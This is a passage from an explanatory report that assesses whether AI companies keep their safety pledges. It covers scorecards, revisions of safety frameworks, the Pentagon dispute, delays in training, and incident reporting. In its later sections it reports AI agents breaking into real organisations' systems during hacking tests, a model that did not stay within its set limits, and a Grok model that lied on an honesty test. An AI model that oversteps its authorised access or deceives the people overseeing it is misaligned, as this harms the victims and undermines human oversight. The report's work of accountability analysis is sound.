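Even a deserved point doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did. Salesforce received its point for protecting children because it took part in a task force against child abuse material, but the source for this dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and from companies that never signed, as King and Lenox had for chemical factories. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect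 that the early signers' practices already fitted the promises better.

Several companies had published accounts of how they kept their promises, and the researchers disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta, for example, said it had shared information by publicly releasing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that it had told other companies or governments something it had not made public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. Such a page gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its word.

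### Who published a safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise that was much easier to check: each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, leading companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed that commitment but said regulation would have to accompany it (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later.

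Going by *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nine of the original 16 had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Of the other seven, Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI running on its devices. Inflection, the French company Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

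By December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft and Nvidia had published a framework, which brought the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. METR still listed six with none, namely the four late companies from the original group plus 01.AI and MiniMax. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

However, a company can meet a deadline with a document that leaves out the difficult part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each of the 12 frameworks contained. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six had conditions for halting both, as the Seoul promise seems to require. These came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.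 The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, had neither.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Having a section on halting development is a fairly low bar for a framework, since the section might say only that the company will think about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, examined the same 12 documents much more closely. They took their standard from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

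Each company's framework was scored on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how the company finds risks, how it decides which are too large, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and an AI company could fairly object that nuclear power had decades to develop its rules. But they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if two criteria count equally and one company scores 80% and 0% on them while another scores 0% and 60%, their totals are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each would score 70%. For the real frameworks, this figure is 54%, three times the median score. So a typical company could improve its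 framework a great deal by promising only things that at least one competitor has already promised.

The gap was largest for the rules on who makes and checks decisions, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Creating such a role and involving auditors don't require a scientific breakthrough. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is harder, and every company scored below 25% on it. Many used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure them, and said only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, so they could keep their word without pausing.

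Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation measures what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and that it records whether a commitment is present without judging how good it is. The scores also go out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, so the 34% describes a document that Anthropic has since replaced.

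### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers much more than written policies, with 37 indicators that include test results, harm to users, protection for whistleblowers and military work. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used news reports, and they also surveyed the companies, five of which answered.

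Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs, and Meta had 1.32, a D+. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mistral failed.

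According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain levels of danger, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. At the end of 2025, these four, Microsoft and G42 were the only companies with written conditions for halting both development and deployment. The institute's index doesn't cover Microsoft or G42.

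This retreat is hard to see in the grades. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B−. Its overall score barely changed from the 2.64 it received a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The reviewers were grading the company's practices as a whole, and a detailed framework with a weakened promise can still be better than a vague one. But someone checking whether a company keeps its promises could easily misread a steady C+ as a sign that nothing had changed.

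### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers are well known for similar views. Two of the indicators strengthen this objection, because companies can get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Someone could run a careful company and disagree with that call.

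The reviewers' views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank, because a strict reviewer grades every company strictly. This is difficult to check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If it published them without the reviewers' names, outsiders could at least see how much the seven disagreed.

Mistral, which came last, objected to the ranking. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need and independent researchers can examine the models. The objection has some merit, since outsiders can test an open model without asking permission. But the developer can't withdraw the model if testers find something dangerous, so careful testing before release matters more. Releasing open weights also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published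 the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

A more basic problem is that the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. The grades also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

Grading companies may still improve the practices being graded. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answer it, up from hardly any at the start. This evidence is modest and comes from the organisation that runs the survey. It is also mixed, since xAI answered earlier surveys but not this one.

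### Where the scorecards agree

The table shows the Seoul signatories that also appear in at least one of the other two exercises. Of the remaining seven, G42, Magic and the South Korean company Naver had published a framework by the end of 2025, Samsung had a partial one, and 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute had none.

| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024, from Wang and colleagues | Safety framework at end of 2025, from METR | Overall grade in July 2026, from Future of Life Institute |
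|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | Published | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | Published | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Published | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ (1.32) |
| IBM | 53% | Partial | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | Published | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | None | Not graded |
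| Z.ai | Did not sign | None | D− (0.88) |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None | F (0.33) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score higher than Meta in both columns. OpenAI and Anthropic swap places between the columns, but their scores on the White House promises differ by only one indicator out of 30. That gap is too small to mean anything, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

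Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee a better grade. The institute's reviewers put xAI below Z.ai, which has no framework. They found that xAI's document gave nobody clear authority to act on its thresholds. They also gave the company a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

The assessments differ far more in the scores they give than in how they rank the companies. Anthropic has 80% on the White House promises from Wang and colleagues, 34% from Stelling and colleagues and a C+ from the institute, and these results are compatible. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing various fairly modest things, while Stelling and colleagues checked whether its written rules matched those of industries where accidents kill people. A company can truthfully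 advertise its 80%, but that score doesn't show whether its rules meet the stricter standard.

The three similar rankings are also not independent evidence, because all three exercises rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well in each of them, whether or not it is careful. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. The rankings most reliably show which companies give outsiders more to examine.

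The scores are much weaker evidence of whether companies will keep promises that require a large sacrifice. Most of the White House points were for things like reports, partnerships and reward schemes, which an opportunist could also do without giving up much. The institute found that four companies had weakened their promises to pause, and those four also received its highest scores.

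## When AI companies revise their own safety rules or pay to keep them

A company seldom needs to openly break a promise it wrote itself, because it can usually rewrite the promise or decide that it doesn't apply. Its track record therefore includes the changes it has made to its rules as much as the sacrifices it has made to keep them.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to be much help in causing a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without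 human help. Each higher level required stricter security and release conditions.

In the policy's central sentence, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic expected the level 3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". A footnote added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

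Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both retained the promise, describing it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of them had been unilateral commitments in the old policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

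Anthropic's recommendation for AI that could do the work of a large, first-rate research team is stricter than its own rules. It recommends that the developer make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the company's own chief executive, could use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, test the model's behaviour and publish the findings. It also says it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. If Anthropic built the system and couldn't make the strong argument, it could continue without breaking its own rules, though it would fall short of its recommendation.

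Anthropic still makes some conditional promises, which apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also has to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its safety rules.

### Whether pausing alone makes anyone safer

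Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

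This argument works only if a careful company lowers the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds itself. Suppose the careful company adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two careless rivals add two points each, for a total of about 5%. If the careful company stops and its rivals don't change, the total falls to about 4%. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if each rival then adds more than half a point of extra risk, perhaps because it gains the careful company's customers or no longer has an example to live up to.

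Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition does restrain AI companies, through what he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing makes its rivals race too, and that it could still set an example from second place. Nobody has measured Anthropic's effects on its rivals' safety practices and on the speed of the field well enough to say which is larger.

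Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could require a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But the problem is real, because anyone testing for capabilities that could halt their own company has a reason to hope they don't find them. Anthropic relieved the pressure by making the result matter less, but the problem is also an argument for letting an outsider run the test.

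In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also admitted that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". His account implies that the policy's own terms allowed the revision, but also that the original promise was weaker than it looked. People who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise have some reason to feel let down, even if the company followed its procedure for changing it.

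Critics and the company disagree less than their tone suggests. Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. She notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. If they were right, a promise to pause that depends only on the company making it was never worth much.

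### Telling a correction from a retreat

Rules written in 2023 for AI systems that didn't yet exist were bound to contain mistakes, so changing them isn't necessarily a bad sign. Outsiders can ask when the company announced the change, what reasons it gave, and whether the new rule would stop it from doing anything it might want to do. Timing matters because a company that revises a rule before knowing whether it will apply has less opportunity to tailor it to its own convenience, and stated reasons matter because outsiders can dispute them. The third question is still necessary because a company can announce a change early and explain it at length, yet adopt a rule too weak to restrict it.

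Anthropic gave a good explanation of why it dropped its promise to pause, but its claim about timing is hard to check. It said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very critical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. So the company apparently had its strongest model in some form in the same month it dropped the promise. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos would have triggered the old rule.

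The new policy does require Anthropic to keep its protections against helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they already were. It must also publish its risk reports, which have to cover any internal model that does large-scale research on its own. These duties would make it harder for the company to conceal a danger, but they wouldn't require it to stop work if it found one.

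OpenAI's April 2025 change was narrower. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI to deploy only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced those ratings with two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, each with its own required safeguards. It added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

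OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. Before relaxing its rules, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. So OpenAI announced the exception before using it and gave a reason, and it could be caught if it failed to make the public acknowledgement. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival has created the exception, and the least careful developer in the world sets the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, which could be very low.

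In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of things it had said since 2018 that it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It had published the list after thousands of employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The promise seems to have influenced at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than it appeared to.

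The 2025 principles have no list of prohibited uses. Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A critic could have pointed to a particular weapon as a breach of the old rule against weapons, but almost anything could count as "appropriate" oversight. Two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Reasonable people hold this view, and it explains why Google might now want to work on weapons, but it doesn't explain why the old rule was mistaken.

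OpenAI's promise of computing power also went wrong, but the company never announced a change. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

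The wording made this hard to prove. "Secured to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't say how much it had secured, or how it would count the team's share. Of the four changes, this one gives outsiders the most reason for distrust, even though the promise had a number in it. In the other cases, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their new rules and readers could compare them with the old ones, but here readers had to rely on people who had left OpenAI.

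### Reading a rule narrowly

A company can also leave a rule in place and argue that it doesn't apply. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them, and she describes three such cases.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. On Gallagher's reading, the company's framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI has no robust way to test for that ability, so on its reading a model could need the safeguards without anyone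 being able to tell. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves a model. That same month, the company released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

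Of the three, xAI had the clearest rule, which was not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher is a campaigner, and the companies would describe these cases differently. But outsiders are worse off when a company reads its rule narrowly than when it openly revises it, because they have no new version to compare with the old one. The xAI case is the easiest to judge because its rule contained a number, which may also make such rules the least attractive for other companies to write.

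### Refusing the Pentagon

In the week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept a different limit under much more pressure. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

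On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to give way. The next day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would apply the label. Anthropic sued in March, and some early court rulings favoured the company while others favoured the government. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

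The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion at the time. The label put much more at risk, since it could drive away other companies that work for the military. The dispute still mattered in October, when Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing listed the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors.

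Outsiders can check this sacrifice better than any other in 2026, because government officials, who had no wish to make Anthropic look principled, announced the punishment themselves. Self-interest could explain part of the refusal, which probably pleased many customers and employees. But a company that cared only about money would more likely have accepted a vaguely worded compromise, especially after the department spelled out its threats.

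The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will keep its limits on what customers do with its models. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop building a model that put it far ahead of its rivals. The pressure came from a customer, and giving in would have meant accepting uses that many of Anthropic's staff opposed. After a breakthrough in its own laboratory, the temptation would come from inside the company, and the staff might feel it as much as the managers.

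### Pauses and withheld models

Most of the other commercial sacrifices of 2026 were delays. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release until June because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. According to a Tech Trenches post, Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public could see from April that Anthropic had a model it wasn't selling widely, but only Anthropic knows when Mythos was ready to sell, or whether other considerations, such as a shortage of computing power, contributed to the delay. According to the same post, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so the restriction worked less well than the company intended.

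OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had attacked other organisations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September.

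OpenAI then halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and says OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set in internal tests.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure and still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Outsiders can confirm that the newer model isn't on sale, but they can't easily check whether training stopped or whether OpenAI's staff still use the shelved model. Self-interest also explains these decisions rather well. After one of its models has broken into another company, even an opportunistic developer would hesitate to release a successor that exceeds its limits, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and new laws. The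 pauses are better evidence that OpenAI can recognise a danger and act on it than that it would make sacrifices to protect others when it wasn't at risk itself. The role of its researchers is more encouraging, because it suggests that people inside the company can object and be heard.

There is less evidence about Google and Meta. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today, but companies often restrict the first release of an expensive product for ordinary commercial reasons. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so it supported his argument. Without an earlier release date or an outside account of the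 problem, it is hard to say what Meta gave up.

These delays also differ from the Pentagon refusal, which was evidence that a company would keep a promise even when doing so hurt it. None of the companies that delayed pointed to an earlier public promise that clearly required it to delay when it did, so the delays mainly show how cautious their managers were in 2026. That is reassuring about those managers, but it gives outsiders little to hold their successors to.

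### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

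The delay involved real work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built heavily restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, losing six weeks would halve its lead unless the rival slowed down too.

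The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, which is purely a guess, a six-week delay would cost roughly $800 million. The company had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford this.

Investors didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that isn't good evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches points out that an important stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. Investors had also known about the delay for a month. In share documents filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to protect itself against theft, and warned that such delays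 could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. It later presented what was apparently the same delay to the public as an example of caution.

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough for training to begin. Tech Trenches still accepts, sensibly, that the company postponed something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risks. Those risks make the filing better evidence than the essay, and Anthropic also had less to gain from making the delay sound noble in the filing. Outside evaluators now work inside the company and might be able to check the dates, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

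Self-interest explains the security work almost completely. A company whose value depends on its models would want to protect them from thieves even if it cared about nobody else. Work on alignment, which tries to make a model behave as people intend, is somewhat better evidence of concern for others, although customers want well-behaved models too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations of marketing, or of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance through strict rules. The new essay, which asks for more legislation, invites the same suspicion. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford mandatory tests and waiting periods far more easily than a smaller competitor trying to catch up.

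People who worry most about AI have nearly the opposite complaint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. On that view, six weeks is far too short even if Anthropic's motives are excellent. Mowshowitz judges from the company's record that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. He had also taken its share documents to mean that it wouldn't slow down alone, but the delay suggests that it will slow down a little, for a period it chooses.

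Anthropic's one new promise alongside the delay was to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. But work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A researcher who uses the new model to fix a training problem might be making the next model safer, more capable or both. If Anthropic published a log of what the model did during those two weeks, outsiders could judge some of these cases.

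## How incidents and employee warnings reach the record

The record that outsiders use to judge an AI company contains only the incidents that somebody made public. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, or nearly did. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year and reports 90% of them, while another has 30 and reports 10%. The public hears about nine incidents at the first company and three at the second, so the second looks safer even though it had three times as many incidents.

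The same distortion can make an improving company look worse. If the second company halved its incidents to 15 and started reporting 60% of them, its public total would rise from three to nine. Customers who judged it by that total would punish it for becoming safer and more honest, and its managers might well decide to report less.

Anyone who knew what share of its incidents a company reports could estimate the total by dividing the number reported by that share. Nine reports at a 90% reporting rate would mean about 10 incidents, and three reports at a 10% rate would mean about 30. Companies don't publish this rate and often can't know it, because some incidents escape their notice too. But outsiders can estimate it from incidents that come to light in other ways. If victims, journalists and researchers independently discover ten incidents at a company, and the company had already reported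 eight of them, its reporting rate is probably around 80%. If it had reported only one, the rate is more like 10%. This assumes that outsiders are as likely to discover unreported incidents as reported ones, and ten incidents is a small sample. Still, it is worth recording who revealed each incident first, because the estimate depends on that information.

### How aviation persuades people to report mistakes

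On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, responded in 1975 by inviting people to report such close calls. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with money from the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts may phone a reporter for details, but they then remove the names and return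 the identifying part of the form. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

The FAA's rules forbid it to use a report sent to NASA to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, someone who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually still avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent, it didn't reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

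NASA excludes accidents and crimes from its confidential reporting system and passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached, so a pilot can't escape punishment for smuggling by reporting it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System reduces reporting bias but doesn't remove it. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to send one. The public also can't use the reports to decide which airline to trust, since NASA removes identities. A similar system for AI could help companies learn from each other's near misses, but outsiders would still need public reports of serious incidents to judge any one company. It would also need different protections for people who report, because a pilot mainly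 fears the regulator, while an AI researcher with a warning mainly fears dismissal or a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) from four companies got into real organisations' systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened during tests of the models' hacking skills.

| Company and target | Date of event | Date the company learned of it | Date of disclosure | Who revealed it first |
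|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, without knowing who was responsible |
| OpenAI: Services Australia, which runs Medicare | June | During a later review, date unclear | By early October | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
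| Meta: one company | Unclear | Probably late July | 5 August | Apparently Meta |

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police as well as the public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. But it may have known earlier that something was wrong, because in its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had noticed the unusual activity itself, without saying when.

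OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April. According to The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* (2026), Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had notified the affected organisations by 27 July. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that none of the organisations had discovered the intrusions before that week, and declined to name them.

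The tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models got out all involved Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July, so the table gives that date for Meta. KTVU dates Meta's case to 5 August and reports that the company blamed a misconfiguration in the test.

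The Australian case is the least well documented. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, one of OpenAI's models retrieved internal files and credentials from a Services Australia system, and OpenAI said the model didn't access anyone's medical records.

### What prompt disclosure shows

The time between an event and its disclosure includes the time a company takes to notice the event and the time it then takes to report it. Taking months to notice an intrusion shows poor monitoring, while noticing it and saying nothing shows a lack of candour. Anthropic took up to about three months to discover its cases, then about a week to publish them. Google learned of its cases only when Irregular told it, roughly two months afterwards, and then kept them from the public for about seven weeks. OpenAI says it worked out its part in the Hugging Face attack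 a day before announcing it.

OpenAI's quick disclosure is weak evidence of honesty. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and the police had a complaint, so even an opportunistic company would probably have admitted its role before an investigator revealed it. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because neither the victims nor the press had noticed anything. But it wasn't entirely selfless, since Anthropic had to tell the three organisations, any of which could have gone public, and OpenAI had already faced the embarrassment of disclosing first.

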